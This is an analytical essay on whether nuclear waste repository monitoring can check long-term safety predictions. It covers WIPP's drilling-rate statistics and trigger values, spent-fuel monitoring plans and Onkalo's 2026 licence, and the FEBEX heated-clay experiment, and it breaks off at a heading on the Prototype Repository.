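The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico is a repository for US nuclear weapons programme waste that contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether it meets the federal rules for long-term disposal. EPA certified the plant in May 1998 and the first waste arrived in March 1999, so there are now more than 25 years of measurements to compare with its performance assessment.

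Workers stack the waste in rooms in a thick bed of salt, about 655 metres underground. Salt at that depth creeps, or flows very slowly, under the weight of the rock above, and over time it should close the rooms and encase the waste. Miners cut the rooms in groups called panels. According to DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal* (2026), about eight panels held some 80,600 cubic metres of waste by March 2026, or 46 per cent of the volume Congress allows.

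### The 10,000-year limits

EPA's standard limits how much radioactivity may reach the surface, or the rock outside a controlled area, in the 10,000 years after closure. Each radioactive isotope has its own limit, which rises with the amount of radioactivity in the repository. Analysts divide the predicted release of each isotope by its limit and add up the ratios. The total must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 1, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 10.

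The 2019 performance assessment predicts no releases if the repository is left undisturbed. The predicted releases come from accidental drilling into the waste by people looking for oil, gas or minerals. Drilling can bring waste directly to the surface. The drill can also pass through the repository and puncture a pocket of pressurised brine in the Castile Formation, the rock layer below, and the brine may then flow up through the waste.

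Federal rules require DOE to monitor for "substantial and detrimental deviations" from the repository's expected performance, using only techniques that do not weaken the isolation of the waste. If a room closes twice as fast as predicted, the salt model is seriously wrong, but the deviation is not detrimental if faster closure seals the waste sooner. Sandia National Laboratories, DOE's scientific adviser for the plant, says in a presentation on the programme that it expects no substantial and detrimental deviations.

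### How DOE chose ten parameters

Before certification, DOE analysed how various quantities affect the repository's performance and selected ten of them to monitor. According to DOE's *Appendix MON-2014 WIPP Monitoring Programs* (2014), five of the ten correspond to inputs to the performance assessment.

| Monitoring parameter | Where the data come from | Input to the performance assessment? |
|---|---|---|
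| Drilling rate | Well records for the whole Delaware Basin | Yes |
| Probability of hitting pressurised brine | Well records, drillers | Yes |
| Groundwater flow | Water levels, mostly monthly | Yes |
| Groundwater composition | Yearly samples from six wells | Yes, but it has little effect on the results |
| Waste activity | Records of every container | Yes |
| Room closure and stresses | Instruments underground | Not directly |
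| Extent of fracturing in the salt | Instruments and mapping underground | Not directly |
| Start of fracturing | Instruments and mapping underground | Not directly |
| Movement of existing fractures | Instruments and mapping underground | Not directly |
| Subsidence of the surface | Levelling survey of 48 markers | Not directly |

The instruments inside the repository measure quantities that the safety calculation does not use. The drilling rate, one of the calculation's most important inputs, comes from commercial databases and state agencies. DOE measures the salt because the readings can provide confidence in its models of how the salt closes in and fractures. It also plans to repeat the subsidence survey, which does not disturb the repository, every ten years for at least a century after the repository closes.

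DOE reviewed the list of ten monitoring parameters in 2003, 2008 and 2013 and left it unchanged each time. Keeping the same parameters produces long records, but conditions around the site have changed. DOE's drilling surveillance programme also logs earthquakes, which are not among the ten parameters, and it recorded 2,485 in the Delaware Basin in the year to August 2023. Earthquakes began to increase sharply in two Texas counties in 2018, after all three reviews.

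### From a measurement to a response

Sandia evaluates the ten parameters every year, and DOE includes the results in its applications to EPA. Sandia compares the measurements with a baseline, which *Monitoring Parameter Assessment per 40 CFR 194.42* (Wagner, 2008) describes as the results of the performance assessment, its models and parameter values, and the arguments for leaving some processes out. Sandia derives trigger values from this baseline and has changed them over the years. *Trigger Value Derivation Report* (Wagner and Kuhlman, 2010) used a revised method to derive a new value for groundwater flow, moved the check on waste activity to a yearly cycle, and dropped three trigger values.

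When a measurement exceeds its trigger value, DOE first considers whether the result is significant, meaning that releases, doses or groundwater contamination exceed the regulatory limits or that DOE expects them to. If the plant exceeds the release limits, or may do so, DOE must stop placing waste immediately and tell EPA within 24 hours. DOE has ten days to report a condition that differs significantly from what its latest application describes but does not risk exceeding those limits.

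Nobody can measure a release in the year 8000, so DOE has to use the performance assessment to judge whether a deviation might lead to one. This test of significance works well if the deviation came from a wrong input. If it came from a process that the model leaves out, the model will calculate no effect from that process, so the test is useful only if someone already suspects that the model is wrong.

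### The drilling rate

The rules prescribe how DOE predicts future drilling. DOE counts the boreholes drilled in the Delaware Basin over the past 100 years that were deep enough to reach the repository, divides by the basin's area of 23,102 square kilometres, and assumes that drilling will continue at the same average rate for 10,000 years. In 1996 the count was 10,804, which gave a predicted rate of 10,804/(23,102 × 100) × 10,000, or 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years.

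DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) gives the figures for every year since then.

| Year (to 31 August) | Deep boreholes in the record | Boreholes per km² per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,804 | 46.8 |
| 2004 | 12,531 | 54.2 |
| 2010 | 14,403 | 62.3 |
| 2016 | 20,429 | 88.4 |
| 2017 | 21,581 | 93.4 |
| 2020 | 28,669 | 124.1 |
| 2023 | 33,737 | 141.6 |

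The rate has tripled, and DOE expects it to keep rising for many years. Small changes in method affect the latest figures. In 2022 DOE began to count boreholes deeper than 2,104 feet (641 metres) instead of 2,150, which adds some boreholes to the total. In 2023 it adopted a revised EPA formula that allows for boreholes of unknown depth or type. The old formula would have given 146.0 for 2023, about 3 per cent more than the published rate.

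A 100-year average responds slowly to a drilling boom. The record grew by 1,152 boreholes between 2016 and 2017. Drilling at that pace for 10,000 years would produce about 499 boreholes per square kilometre, more than five times the official rate for 2017. But a single year makes up only a hundredth of the average, so the official rate rose by only 5 boreholes per square kilometre. With few old wells dropping out of the record, another 31 years of drilling at the 2017 pace would raise the rate to only about 250 per square kilometre.

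Figures for a single year are somewhat unreliable because operators can file records up to two years after drilling a well. The record grew by 4,261 boreholes in the year to August 2020 and by 376 in the following year, a difference probably due to late filing as well as changes in drilling. The drilling rate still appears high by other counts. In the year to August 2023, operators completed 1,174 deep wells in the basin and started about 1,500, equivalent to about 510 and 650 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years.

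A stricter check of the 1996 prediction counts only boreholes added to the record since then. At 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years, the whole basin should have gained about 108 a year, or 2,900 in 27 years. The record gained 22,933, nearly eight times as many. The two official rates, 46.8 and 141.6, differ by only a factor of three because the later average still includes most of the quiet decades in the earlier one. The change in the depth limit accounts for some of the gain but could not explain a difference this large.

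The rule is defensible because nobody can forecast the oil industry for 10,000 years, and the present boom will not last anything like that long. Using a century's average is a convention that saves DOE and EPA from arguing about the unknowable. That seems to me a fair way to write regulations, but it makes the drilling rate a poor candidate for retrospective validation. If nobody meant the rate as a forecast, a good match with later drilling would not have supported the safety case either.

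The drilling rate once had a trigger value. An earlier revision of the trigger values recommended a reassessment when the rate exceeded it, which was expected within a few years. Wagner and Kuhlman removed it in 2010, along with the trigger values for two of the fracturing parameters, although Sandia's 2008 procedure called for every parameter to have one. There is a practical case for removing it, since DOE publishes the rate every year and uses it in each new performance assessment, and a trigger value that is exceeded every year soon stops being a useful warning. But without one, the yearly check no longer requires anyone to work out, before the next full assessment, how a much higher rate would affect the predicted releases.

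The rules also require DOE to assume that future drillers will use the methods in use when it prepares its application. In 1996 horizontal wells were uncommon in the basin because they cost more. In the year to August 2023, all 29 wells completed in the nine townships around the site had horizontal sections. Some changes favour the safety case. The share of plugged wells near the site with solid cement through much of the salt rose from 4.0 per cent in the figures for the 2014 application to 17.3 per cent in 2023, though DOE changed the survey area in between.

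DOE monitors air drilling even though the performance assessment excludes it. Critics of the 1996 application argued that drilling with compressed air instead of mud could cause much larger releases. DOE searched 3,349 well files and found seven possible cases of air drilling through the salt at the depth of the repository, and EPA agreed to leave the practice out of the assessment. DOE still checks new well records in the New Mexico part of the basin and has found no sign that air drilling is becoming common. Few excluded processes get this much attention, and air drilling does because outsiders objected to its exclusion.

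### Encounters with brine

In 1996 DOE put the probability that a borehole would hit a pressurised brine pocket at 8 per cent. EPA required a range of 1 to 60 per cent instead, and the higher values had no significant effect on the repository's predicted performance. DOE kept EPA's range in its 2004 and 2009 applications. For 2014 it proposed a new distribution that took account of wells drilled near the known brine pockets without hitting one. EPA rejected the proposal and chose its own distribution, which DOE used in 2019.

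One count of the drilling record gives 34 encounters in 678 boreholes, or 5.0 per cent. If the true probability were 8 per cent and the boreholes were independent, the expected number would be 54, and a count as low as 34 would occur well under 1 per cent of the time. The record therefore suggests that DOE's original figure of 8 per cent was too high, and so erred on the safe side. The record barely tests EPA's range, because any count from 7 to 406 would have fallen within it.

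Even the comparison with 8 per cent is weaker than it looks, because the boreholes are not a random sample of the ground under the repository. Operators choose where to drill for oil, and brine pockets cluster. Five of the 40 encounters DOE now lists are within a single square mile.

Reporting is a bigger problem. Ten of the 40 encounters came after DOE collected the data for its 1996 application, and DOE learned of six of those ten because staff doing field work happened to talk to drillers. DOE also sends operators a yearly survey, but answering is voluntary and the last replies came in 2016. The newest well on the list dates from June 2013. If drillers have hit brine since then without reporting it, each additional well has lowered the apparent frequency of encounters. DOE is looking for other ways to collect the information. EPA still requires its own distribution, so the new data do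 not directly affect the calculation.

### Room closure

Underground instruments measure how quickly the walls, floors and roofs of the rooms close in and how the surrounding salt stretches and cracks. Staff read some instruments by hand, and data loggers send readings from others to a computer on the surface. DOE collects readings at least every three months and publishes an analysis every year.

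The trigger value is a tenfold increase in the rate at which a room closes, so increases of 108 to 200 per cent, or about two to three times the earlier rate, did not reach it. A room that had been closing by 5 centimetres a year would have to close by 50 centimetres a year before the trigger applied. Measurement error cannot justify such a wide margin, because the instruments can easily detect a doubling.

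A better justification is that closure rates change for reasons that matter little over 10,000 years. For example, mining a new room shifts the load on its neighbours, and a cracked roof sags faster than an intact one. The closure rate is also not a direct input to the performance assessment. But DOE monitors closure to gain confidence in its model of salt creep, and a check that allows a ninefold increase can provide very little confidence. There was reason for a stricter check, because the first rooms at the site had closed faster than early models predicted.

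DOE has meanwhile lost space in Panels 1, 7 and 9 because the ground deteriorated, and the radioactive release of February 2014 contaminated parts of Panels 7 and 9. The lost capacity amounts to about 1.8 panels. For the next panels, DOE plans to widen the outer supporting pillars from 200 to 400 feet and the spacing between panels from 200 to about 300 feet. DOE uses the same kind of measurement to find unstable ground, and a tenfold threshold would be far too high for that.

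### Gaps in the record

The underground record is incomplete. Some extensometers, which measure how the rock stretches, have failed, and one data logger went out of service and was not replaced. The record also has a gap after February 2014, when a truck fire and the radioactive release interrupted normal work underground. DOE did not resume placing waste until January 2017, and it has abandoned Panel 9.

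Missing readings can bias the record of room closure as well as shorten it. Moving rock can break the instruments that measure it, and people stop entering rooms when the roof becomes dangerous, so the missing readings may come disproportionately from places where the salt moved fastest. Manual readings also end when workers barricade a full room. Much of the record therefore describes open, ventilated rooms, whereas the safety case depends on what happens after the salt reaches the waste.

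DOE has also deliberately reduced some measurements. It sampled the groundwater twice a year until 2012, then switched to once a year because 15 years of data had shown little or no change. The switch was sensible, but halving the number of readings over the same period makes the standard error of a trend about 40 per cent larger if the errors are independent.

Losing an underground instrument has no immediate effect on the performance assessment, because none of the assessment's inputs come directly from the instrument's readings. The loss is therefore easy to tolerate, but it permanently removes evidence about the creep model, since DOE cannot go back and measure how a room closed in 2015.

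### Recertification

DOE's main response to deviations is to update the whole safety case. The law provides for recertification every five years, and DOE submitted applications in 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2019. Each application contains new data and a new performance assessment. EPA then decides whether the plant still complies, and it has recertified the plant every time, most recently in May 2022.

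The process takes so long that some of the data are years old when EPA makes its decision. The 2019 application used waste figures up to the end of 2017, more than four years before the decision. The drilling rate also changes in the meantime. DOE's *Delaware Basin Annual Report* (2005) gives the rate in the 2004 application as 52.5, a level already reached in 2002. The rate was 99.1 in 2018, the last full year before the 2019 application, and had risen another 43 per cent by 2023.

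The 2019 performance assessment took into account DOE's decisions not to install closures at the entrances to four panels, to abandon Panel 9 and to add a shaft. It also updated various technical parameters. The average total release was slightly higher than in the 2014 assessment, and DOE calls the increase marginal and the result fully compliant. Because this comparison combines the effects of all the changes, a decrease from one could partly hide a large increase from another.

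Changes between applications need separate approval. DOE asked to build two panels to replace the lost space, and EPA approved them in August 2025 (Radwaste Solutions, *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP*, 2025). Mining of the first panel had begun in December 2023, two months after New Mexico renewed the plant's hazardous waste permit.

DOE now proposes seven more panels, which would extend disposal to about 2083. In 1997 it expected to need the equivalent of ten panels and 35 years for the same volume of waste. DOE says it had little experience at the time and assumed that waste would arrive in full, efficiently packed containers. These assumptions were optimistic for predicting the number of panels, although DOE describes them as very conservative. To support the new plan, DOE ran another set of 10,000-year calculations, in which average releases again stay below the limits. It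 did not submit these calculations to EPA as a demonstration of compliance.

The next full application is due by 26 November 2026, up to two years and eight months later than under the previous schedule. EPA agreed to the delay to allow more time for experiments and for exchanges with DOE and the public. Work on the application was under way by March 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory first issued *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for the CRA-2026 Performance Assessment* (2025), a set of chemical inputs. In August 2026, DOE still listed the 2019 application as its latest.

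### Can a revised baseline still fail?

Each recertification replaces the old assumptions with new ones. DOE may be learning from experience, since a safety case should account for 27 years of drilling. But the updates could also hide errors in earlier predictions, because a prediction that DOE keeps adjusting to fit the data will always stay close to the data.

The drilling rate mostly supports the kinder reading. Revisions to the rate have made it harder for DOE to show compliance, because more drilling raises the predicted releases and the release limits have not changed. The safety case would fail if a higher rate pushed the predicted releases over the limits, so it can still be refuted, though only by a calculation.

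EPA's record is also partly reassuring. EPA overruled DOE on the brine probability more than once, and in its 2017 decision and again in 2022 it identified analyses that DOE should improve. The unbroken series of approvals is weaker evidence, because either a sound repository or a lenient regulator would produce it.

The trigger values fit the harsher reading better. A trigger value is useful only if a plausible measurement can exceed it and someone must then respond. Sandia foresaw that the drilling rate would exceed its limit and later removed the limit, and the closure rate could triple without any formal consequence. Neither decision was secret, and neither shows that the repository is unsafe.

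DOE could update its baseline and still check its earlier forecasts by comparing the predictions in each application with what happened afterwards. For the drilling rate, the count of new boreholes since 1996 allows this comparison, and DOE already publishes the yearly counts. DOE could also rerun each old performance assessment, changing one input at a time, to show how much of the change in releases came from drilling and how much from new models or a new layout.

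## Monitoring planned for spent-fuel repositories

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lies in salt and takes waste that gives off little heat. Spent reactor fuel is far hotter, and Finland and Sweden plan to bury theirs in granite-like rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. No country has yet begun disposing of spent fuel in a deep repository, although Finland licensed its Onkalo repository in October 2026. Monitoring at such repositories is therefore still mostly at the planning stage, and the plans differ in what the monitoring could detect.

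### Why radiation readings reveal little

If a repository behaves as its safety case predicts, instruments around it should detect no radioactivity from the waste for thousands of years. Even a canister that leaked from the first day would be hard to detect, because water would have to enter and dissolve some of the fuel, and the dissolved atoms would then have to diffuse through the surrounding clay. This diffusion takes roughly L²/D, where L is the thickness of the clay and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly a substance spreads. Iodine hardly binds to clay, so its D might be 10⁻¹⁰ square metres a second, and it would cross 0.35 metres of clay in about 40 years. An element that binds strongly might have a D of 10⁻¹³ and take about 40,000 years. Several hundred metres of rock would still separate the atoms from the surface.

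A century of radiation readings at the natural background level is almost as likely with defective canisters as with sound ones, so it is only weak evidence that the canisters are sound. Operators still measure radiation to protect their workers and to check what the surface plant discharges. They also need a record of natural radon and fallout from past nuclear weapons tests, so that nobody later mistakes either for a leak. To test the long-term safety case, however, they have to measure things that change sooner than radiation levels.

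### Quantities that change early

| Quantity | Prediction it tests | Period in which a deviation could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How well the clay and rock carry heat away from the canister | Months to decades; the clay is hottest after roughly 10 to 20 years |
| Water pressure in the rock | How far the open tunnels drain the rock, and how it recovers | From the first excavation; full recovery only after closure |
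| Clay saturation | How fast groundwater soaks into the buffer | Years to decades in wet rock, centuries or more in dry rock |
| Swelling pressure | Whether the clay expands enough to fill gaps and block flow | Rises with saturation, so equally slow in dry rock |
| Rock movement | Whether excavation and heat crack the rock or shift its fractures | During excavation and the first decades of heating |
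| Groundwater chemistry | Whether the water stays as harmless to copper and clay as the analysts assumed | Years to decades for the effects of construction |

Temperature is the easiest quantity to predict and measure. Heat spreads through granite over a distance of about √(κt), where t is time and κ, the thermal diffusivity, is around 40 square metres a year. It travels about 35 metres in 30 years and 430 metres in about 4,600 years. A few decades of readings therefore test predictions only for the rock close to the tunnels. They also reveal mistakes in loading or spacing the canisters, which could overheat the clay. Many designs keep the clay below 100°C so that it can still swell.

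Readings from the clay are harder to interpret. Some holes in tight rock receive so little water that the buffer may need centuries to saturate, so dry clay after 30 years may be what the safety case predicts. Suppose one model predicts a final swelling pressure of 8 megapascals and another predicts 3, and both predict only a tenth of the final pressure by year 20, or 0.8 and 0.3 megapascals. If pressure varies by half a megapascal from one spot to the next, a single sensor cannot distinguish between the models, although the clay might block water well in one case and poorly in the other.

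Open tunnels drain the surrounding rock for as long as the repository operates, so water-pressure readings test the groundwater model while water flows towards the tunnels. The safety case, however, depends mainly on how water flows after the tunnels have filled. Excavation also lets geologists make blind predictions of the fractures and inflow in each new stretch of tunnel and check them within weeks. Posiva, the company that built Onkalo, made such comparisons as the tunnel advanced. A series of them is probably the best evidence about the rock available before disposal starts.

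Engineers monitor rock movement with gauges on fractures and networks of sensors that locate very small earthquakes. The Finnish and Swedish canisters must survive a slip of 5 centimetres on a fracture that crosses the hole holding the canister. The earthquakes most likely to cause such a slip would come when a future ice sheet melts, so decades without one give reassurance about the effects of mining and heat but little about the main hazard.

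Copper canisters corrode too slowly to measure directly, but monitoring can track groundwater chemistry instead. Once the oxygen from the open tunnels has gone, sulphide in the groundwater is the main threat to copper. If sulphide rises well above the level analysts assumed, their corrosion prediction is in doubt, even if every canister still looks new. Low sulphide readings are weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because levels may be higher at some canisters than at the sampling points.

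### Choosing parameters from a safety case

A repository's safety case may describe hundreds of processes, and nobody can monitor them all. The European Union funded two projects on how to choose which ones to monitor. MoDeRn ran from 2009 to 2013 and set out a workflow that starts with the reasons for monitoring and ends with the use of the results. Modern2020 ran from 2015 to 2019 and developed the workflow's selection step into a more detailed screening method. Andra, the French waste agency, coordinated both projects.

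The method starts with the purpose of monitoring, which may be to support the long-term safety case, decide whether to proceed to the next stage of construction, or answer local people's concerns. The same sensor can serve several purposes, but each purpose determines how accurate the sensor has to be and who needs the result.

Next, the team asks whether each process in the safety case matters to safety and whether monitoring it would add to existing knowledge. Water uptake by the clay clearly meets both criteria, because the clay has to swell to work as intended, and the rate depends on local rock that laboratory tests cannot reproduce. Radioactive decay of the fuel matters just as much, but physicists already know the rates far better than any sensor in the repository could measure them.

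The team then chooses quantities to measure for each remaining process. For water uptake, these might be humidity in the clay, its swelling pressure, or the water pressure at the rock wall. Analysts calculate how much each quantity should change during the monitoring period, with a range, and check whether the expected change is large enough to detect. The safety case must therefore include predictions for the next 50 years, which analysts may not have reported when calculating doses in the distant future.

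The team next asks whether an instrument exists that is accurate enough, will last long enough and will not damage the barrier it is meant to check. Copper corrosion usually fails this test, though it passes all the earlier ones. The programme can then look for a substitute to measure, such as sulphide in the groundwater or small copper samples in a separate test hole.

Finally, the team considers the remaining parameters together. It may measure one quantity with two types of instrument to guard against sensor drift, and leave another quantity out. The team decides how many places to instrument and records why it rejected the other parameters. It reviews the list when the design, the safety case or the available sensors change.

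Modern2020's partners tried the method on Finnish, French, German and other repository designs. People using it still have to judge how important a process is and how much additional knowledge is worth, so it does not produce a single correct list. The method's advantage is that others can see and dispute those judgements.

The method still misses any process that the safety case wrongly excludes, and it leaves out very slow ones even when they are important. Broad measurements that don't test a specific prediction would partly correct this, such as testing water samples for many substances instead of the two or three that the corrosion model uses. These measurements would be hard to justify by the method's own criteria, which is a reason to reserve part of the budget for them.

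### Planning for an unexpected result

Both projects advised programmes to plan their response before the data arrive. A large programme will get odd readings. If each of 200 sensors has a predicted range that should contain its reading 95 per cent of the time, about ten readings will be outside their ranges at any moment, even if every model is right. Wider ranges reduce false alarms but also hide real deviations.

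If the swelling pressure measured in one hole after 20 years is half the lowest predicted value, the operator first checks the sensor against its neighbours and its calibration record. If the reading seems real, the operator next checks the construction record, since a wider gap around the clay blocks would lower the pressure. The operator may then check whether other holes show the same pattern, and analysts recalculate how the clay would perform at the lower pressure.

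If a deviation matters, the most realistic response is often to change the design of the remaining tunnels. A repository that takes a century to fill can benefit greatly from what its operator learns in the first decade. Those lessons help much less with canisters already in place, because retrieving them is expensive and exposes workers to new risks. A good plan therefore states who decides, how soon, and whom they must tell. It also sets the conditions for stopping before anyone has an interest in explaining away a particular reading.

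### Performance confirmation in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for Yucca Mountain, the proposed spent-fuel repository in Nevada, requires the operator to run a programme of "performance confirmation". The programme consists of tests, experiments and analyses that evaluate whether the information behind the licence was adequate. It must show, where practicable, whether underground conditions stay within the limits assumed in the licensing review and whether the barriers work as intended. It starts during site investigation and continues until permanent closure.

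That is very close to a legal definition of retrospective validation. Besides sensors, the rule calls for mapping of the tunnels, tests of seals and backfill, and laboratory work on waste packages. If measurements differ significantly from the design assumptions, DOE must work out whether the design needs to change, and must report to the commission. The European method gives better guidance on why to prioritize one parameter over another, but it has no legal force, and each country decides what to do with it.

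DOE planned 20 activities for Yucca Mountain. In the most inventive, it would have given one tunnel less ventilation than the others, so that the rock and packages there reached, decades early, the hot conditions expected after closure. DOE could then have checked part of its long-term prediction by measurement. It applied for a construction licence in 2008, but the government abandoned the project soon afterwards, so nobody knows how well DOE would have responded to an unwelcome result.

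The word "confirmation" in the rule's title has attracted some suspicion because it suggests that the answer is already known. The rule's text is more neutral, since it requires checking whether conditions are within limits. However, the phrase "where practicable" could excuse leaving out the measurements that are both the most difficult and the most informative.

### Sensors, cables and test sections

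A sensor beside a canister has to withstand heat, radiation, salty water and the pressure of swelling clay, and nobody can reach it for repair. If 3 per cent of the working sensors failed each year, about 40 per cent would still work after 30 years and about 5 per cent after a century. The readings of those still working may also have drifted. Some humidity sensors stop giving useful readings when the clay becomes saturated, which is when the readings would be most interesting. Optical fibres help because one fibre can measure temperature along its whole length, but they can also break.

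Monitoring cables may weaken the barriers that the safety case relies on. A cable from the clay to an open tunnel has to pass through the plug that seals the disposal tunnel, and water may follow it. The clay may swell around the cable and close the gap, but then the safety case has to account for how the insulation ages over thousands of years. Instrumenting every hole would help the operator understand the barriers, but it might slightly weaken all of them.

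Wireless transmission avoids the cable, but wet clay absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls to about 37 per cent over a distance of 503√(ρ/f) metres, where ρ is the electrical resistivity of the ground in ohm-metres and f is the frequency in hertz. In clay with a resistivity of 10 ohm-metres, that distance is 1.6 metres at 1 million hertz and 50 metres at 1,000 hertz. Low frequencies reach further but carry little data and require large antennas. In MoDeRn, Dutch researchers sent data from an underground laboratory in Belgium to the surface, 225 metres above. The slow rate is enough for a few temperature readings a week. Power is a harder problem because batteries run down, so researchers in Modern2020 studied ways to draw electricity from the heat of the waste.

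Operators can also concentrate the instruments in a part of the repository where a weaker barrier would matter less. Swiss law requires a pilot facility, separate from the main repository, with a small but representative amount of waste. Other programmes have considered sacrificial sections, which the operator fills, monitors and later takes apart. Scientists can then cut samples from the clay and examine the canister's surface, and they learn far more this way than from sensors.

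A pilot section tests physical processes better than it tests workmanship. If ten instrumented canisters all perform well, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the proportion of bad canisters in the whole repository is still 26 per cent, even if the ten are a random sample. They probably won't be, since crews take more care in a closely watched section. For faults in welding or installation, the inspection records of all the canisters are better evidence.

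### Local communities and monitoring after closure

Social scientists in the MoDeRn project found that specialists tended to see monitoring as a way to confirm that the repository behaves as expected, while members of the public wanted it to look for things the specialists had not expected. The public's request is scientifically sound, because that kind of monitoring is more likely to reveal a process missing from the safety case.

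Modern2020 involved residents of Belgian, Finnish, French and Swedish communities in its discussions. Their concerns included who would see the data, whether anyone independent of the operator would check them, and what would happen after a bad result. An operator can address much of this without adding sensors, by publishing readings beside the predictions and agreeing on the response plan with the community. If it adds instruments purely to reassure people, it should tell them that a radiation detector reading zero for a century is weak evidence of safety.

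The sharpest disagreement is about monitoring after closure, when the safety case is not allowed to rely on it. Many specialists oppose placing monitoring equipment inside the barriers, because it needs power and a path for the data, and because later generations would have to do the monitoring without having agreed to it. They also ask what those generations would do about an alarm from a sealed tunnel 400 metres down. Residents can reply that the people who benefited from the electricity should not decide when everyone else stops monitoring.

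Satellites can track ground movement, and boreholes well away from the tunnels can supply water samples, without harming any barrier. These measurements would probably detect nothing for a very long time, whatever the state of the canisters, but they would keep people aware of the site and give later scientists a continuous record. That seems enough to justify a modest cost. Instruments in the clay need a stronger justification, and they are most useful before closure, when the operator can still change something.

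### Onkalo

Posiva began monitoring the island of Olkiluoto before it started excavating Onkalo in 2004. Its programme covers rock movement, groundwater flow and chemistry, the surface environment and the engineered barriers. The early start matters because nobody can measure undisturbed groundwater once a tunnel has drained it.

Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK, assessed the construction plans in 2015, and Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021. The ministry asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline three times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explained in December 2025 that the main remaining uncertainties concerned long-term safety. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans and still had to show how the new clay would perform. Changes Posiva made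 to the disposal system after applying had also contributed to the delay.

Eight months later, on 4 August 2026, STUK concluded that the repository met the safety requirements. STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. It also includes STUK's proposed conditions for the licence. Within ten years, Posiva should complete its first periodic safety review and update the long-term safety case to match the disposal system it actually brings into use. It should also submit detailed plans and a safety case for the hall for low- and intermediate-level waste before building it.

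The ministry describes the first of these conditions as bringing the review forward (TEM, 2026). Finnish rules have required a new version of a repository's long-term safety case every 15 years unless the licence sets another interval. The earlier date is sensible for the first facility of its kind. The requirement that the safety case match the system in use is at least as important for later checks, because a safety case written for one clay is a poor baseline for measurements in another.

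The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence allows up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, and includes the ten-year deadline for both documents. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) adds that the licence runs to the end of 2070. Disposal should continue until the 2120s, so Posiva will need another licence decision long before it closes the repository.

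Disposal had not begun when the government issued the licence. STUK must first inspect the facility and confirm that it meets every condition for safe operation. In August, Posiva's chief executive had called readiness by the end of 2026 an "ambitious goal", World Nuclear News reported in *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. In October the company still had tests and inspections to finish and gave no date for starting disposal.

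The first review will have limited evidence about the long term. Posiva plans to place at most 60 canisters a year, so it would have placed no more than 600 by October 2036, fewer than a fifth of the total. The oldest clay would have been in place for less than ten years. It might not yet have reached its highest temperature, and in dry holes it would have taken up little water.

The review can provide much more evidence about whether Posiva builds what the safety case describes. By 2036 Posiva should have records of hundreds of welds, clay installations and newly excavated holes to compare with its plans. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, expects the early years to provide the first experience of how the plans, methods and systems work in practice. A departure from the plan found at that stage would affect a small share of the canisters, and Posiva could still correct it for the rest.

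Later checks will depend on which records people keep. The licence requires Posiva to specify and store the data essential to disposal, so that the Finnish state, which takes over responsibility for the fuel after closure, can use them. The archive would also need to include Posiva's original predictions for each tunnel, including those it has since replaced.

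## Long field experiments and natural analogues

Experimenters in underground laboratories in Switzerland and Sweden have heated clay similar to Onkalo's for up to two decades. They build part of a repository at or near full size, with electric heaters in place of the fuel, and calculate how it should behave. They then seal it, heat it and record sensor readings for years before digging it up and comparing the results with their calculations.

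A sensor measures conditions at one point over time, while an excavation lets engineers measure the clay's water content and density at thousands of points on one date and test the old sensors. But excavation ends the experiment, so the largest tests have two sections that engineers excavate years apart.

### FEBEX

The Full-scale Engineered Barriers Experiment (FEBEX) stood in a granite tunnel at the Grimsel Test Site in Switzerland and followed the Spanish repository design. According to Nagra, the Swiss waste agency, the sealed section was 14 metres long. Compacted clay blocks filled the space around two steel heaters, each 4.5 metres long and 0.9 metres across. Heating began in 1997. Engineers removed one heater and the clay around it in 2002 and left the other running until 2015, when they dug out the rest.

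*The FEBEX benchmark test* sets out what modelling teams had to predict. They first predicted how much water would flow into the tunnel and how water pressure in the rock would change as the tunnel was bored. They then predicted temperature, humidity, stress and movement at chosen points in the clay, and finally how the rock would respond to the heat.

The teams predicted temperature in the rock best, some of them very precisely. Saturated granite conducts heat at an almost constant rate, and little water moves through it to carry heat away. Temperature in the clay was harder to predict because wet clay conducts heat better than dry clay, so an error in the water content produces an error in the temperature.

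SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, reports that every model reproduced the gradual wetting of the clay. However, the models often predicted too little drying beside the heater and tended to predict too little water in the clay at the end. Letting water enter the modelled clay faster would correct the final saturation but probably make the drying error worse, so the fault may lie in the equations for water vapour, which the heat drives outwards through the clay.

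The models gave reasonable values for the total stress in the clay. Their values for swelling pressure were harder to assess because nobody was sure the measurements were reliable. This gap matters because the clay has to swell to seal the tunnel.

The 2002 excavation showed that the density of the clay was far from uniform. As Bosch points out, the two excavations gave the distribution of water and density at two times, so modellers could fit a model to the 2002 samples and test it on those from 2015. *Pre-dismantling THM modelling of the FEBEX in situ experiment* contains calculations of density and saturation made before the final excavation, including the effect of switching off the heater. These calculations could not have used the last set of samples, though the modellers could draw on 18 years of sensor readings.

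Nagra concludes that the clay formed a highly saturated outer layer with low permeability and significant swelling pressure, and that water did not follow a preferential path through it. Nagra takes this to show that the clay performs as required while it saturates. That conclusion is fair for the early years in one short tunnel, but an experiment with only two heaters provides little evidence about workmanship.

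### The Prototype Repository

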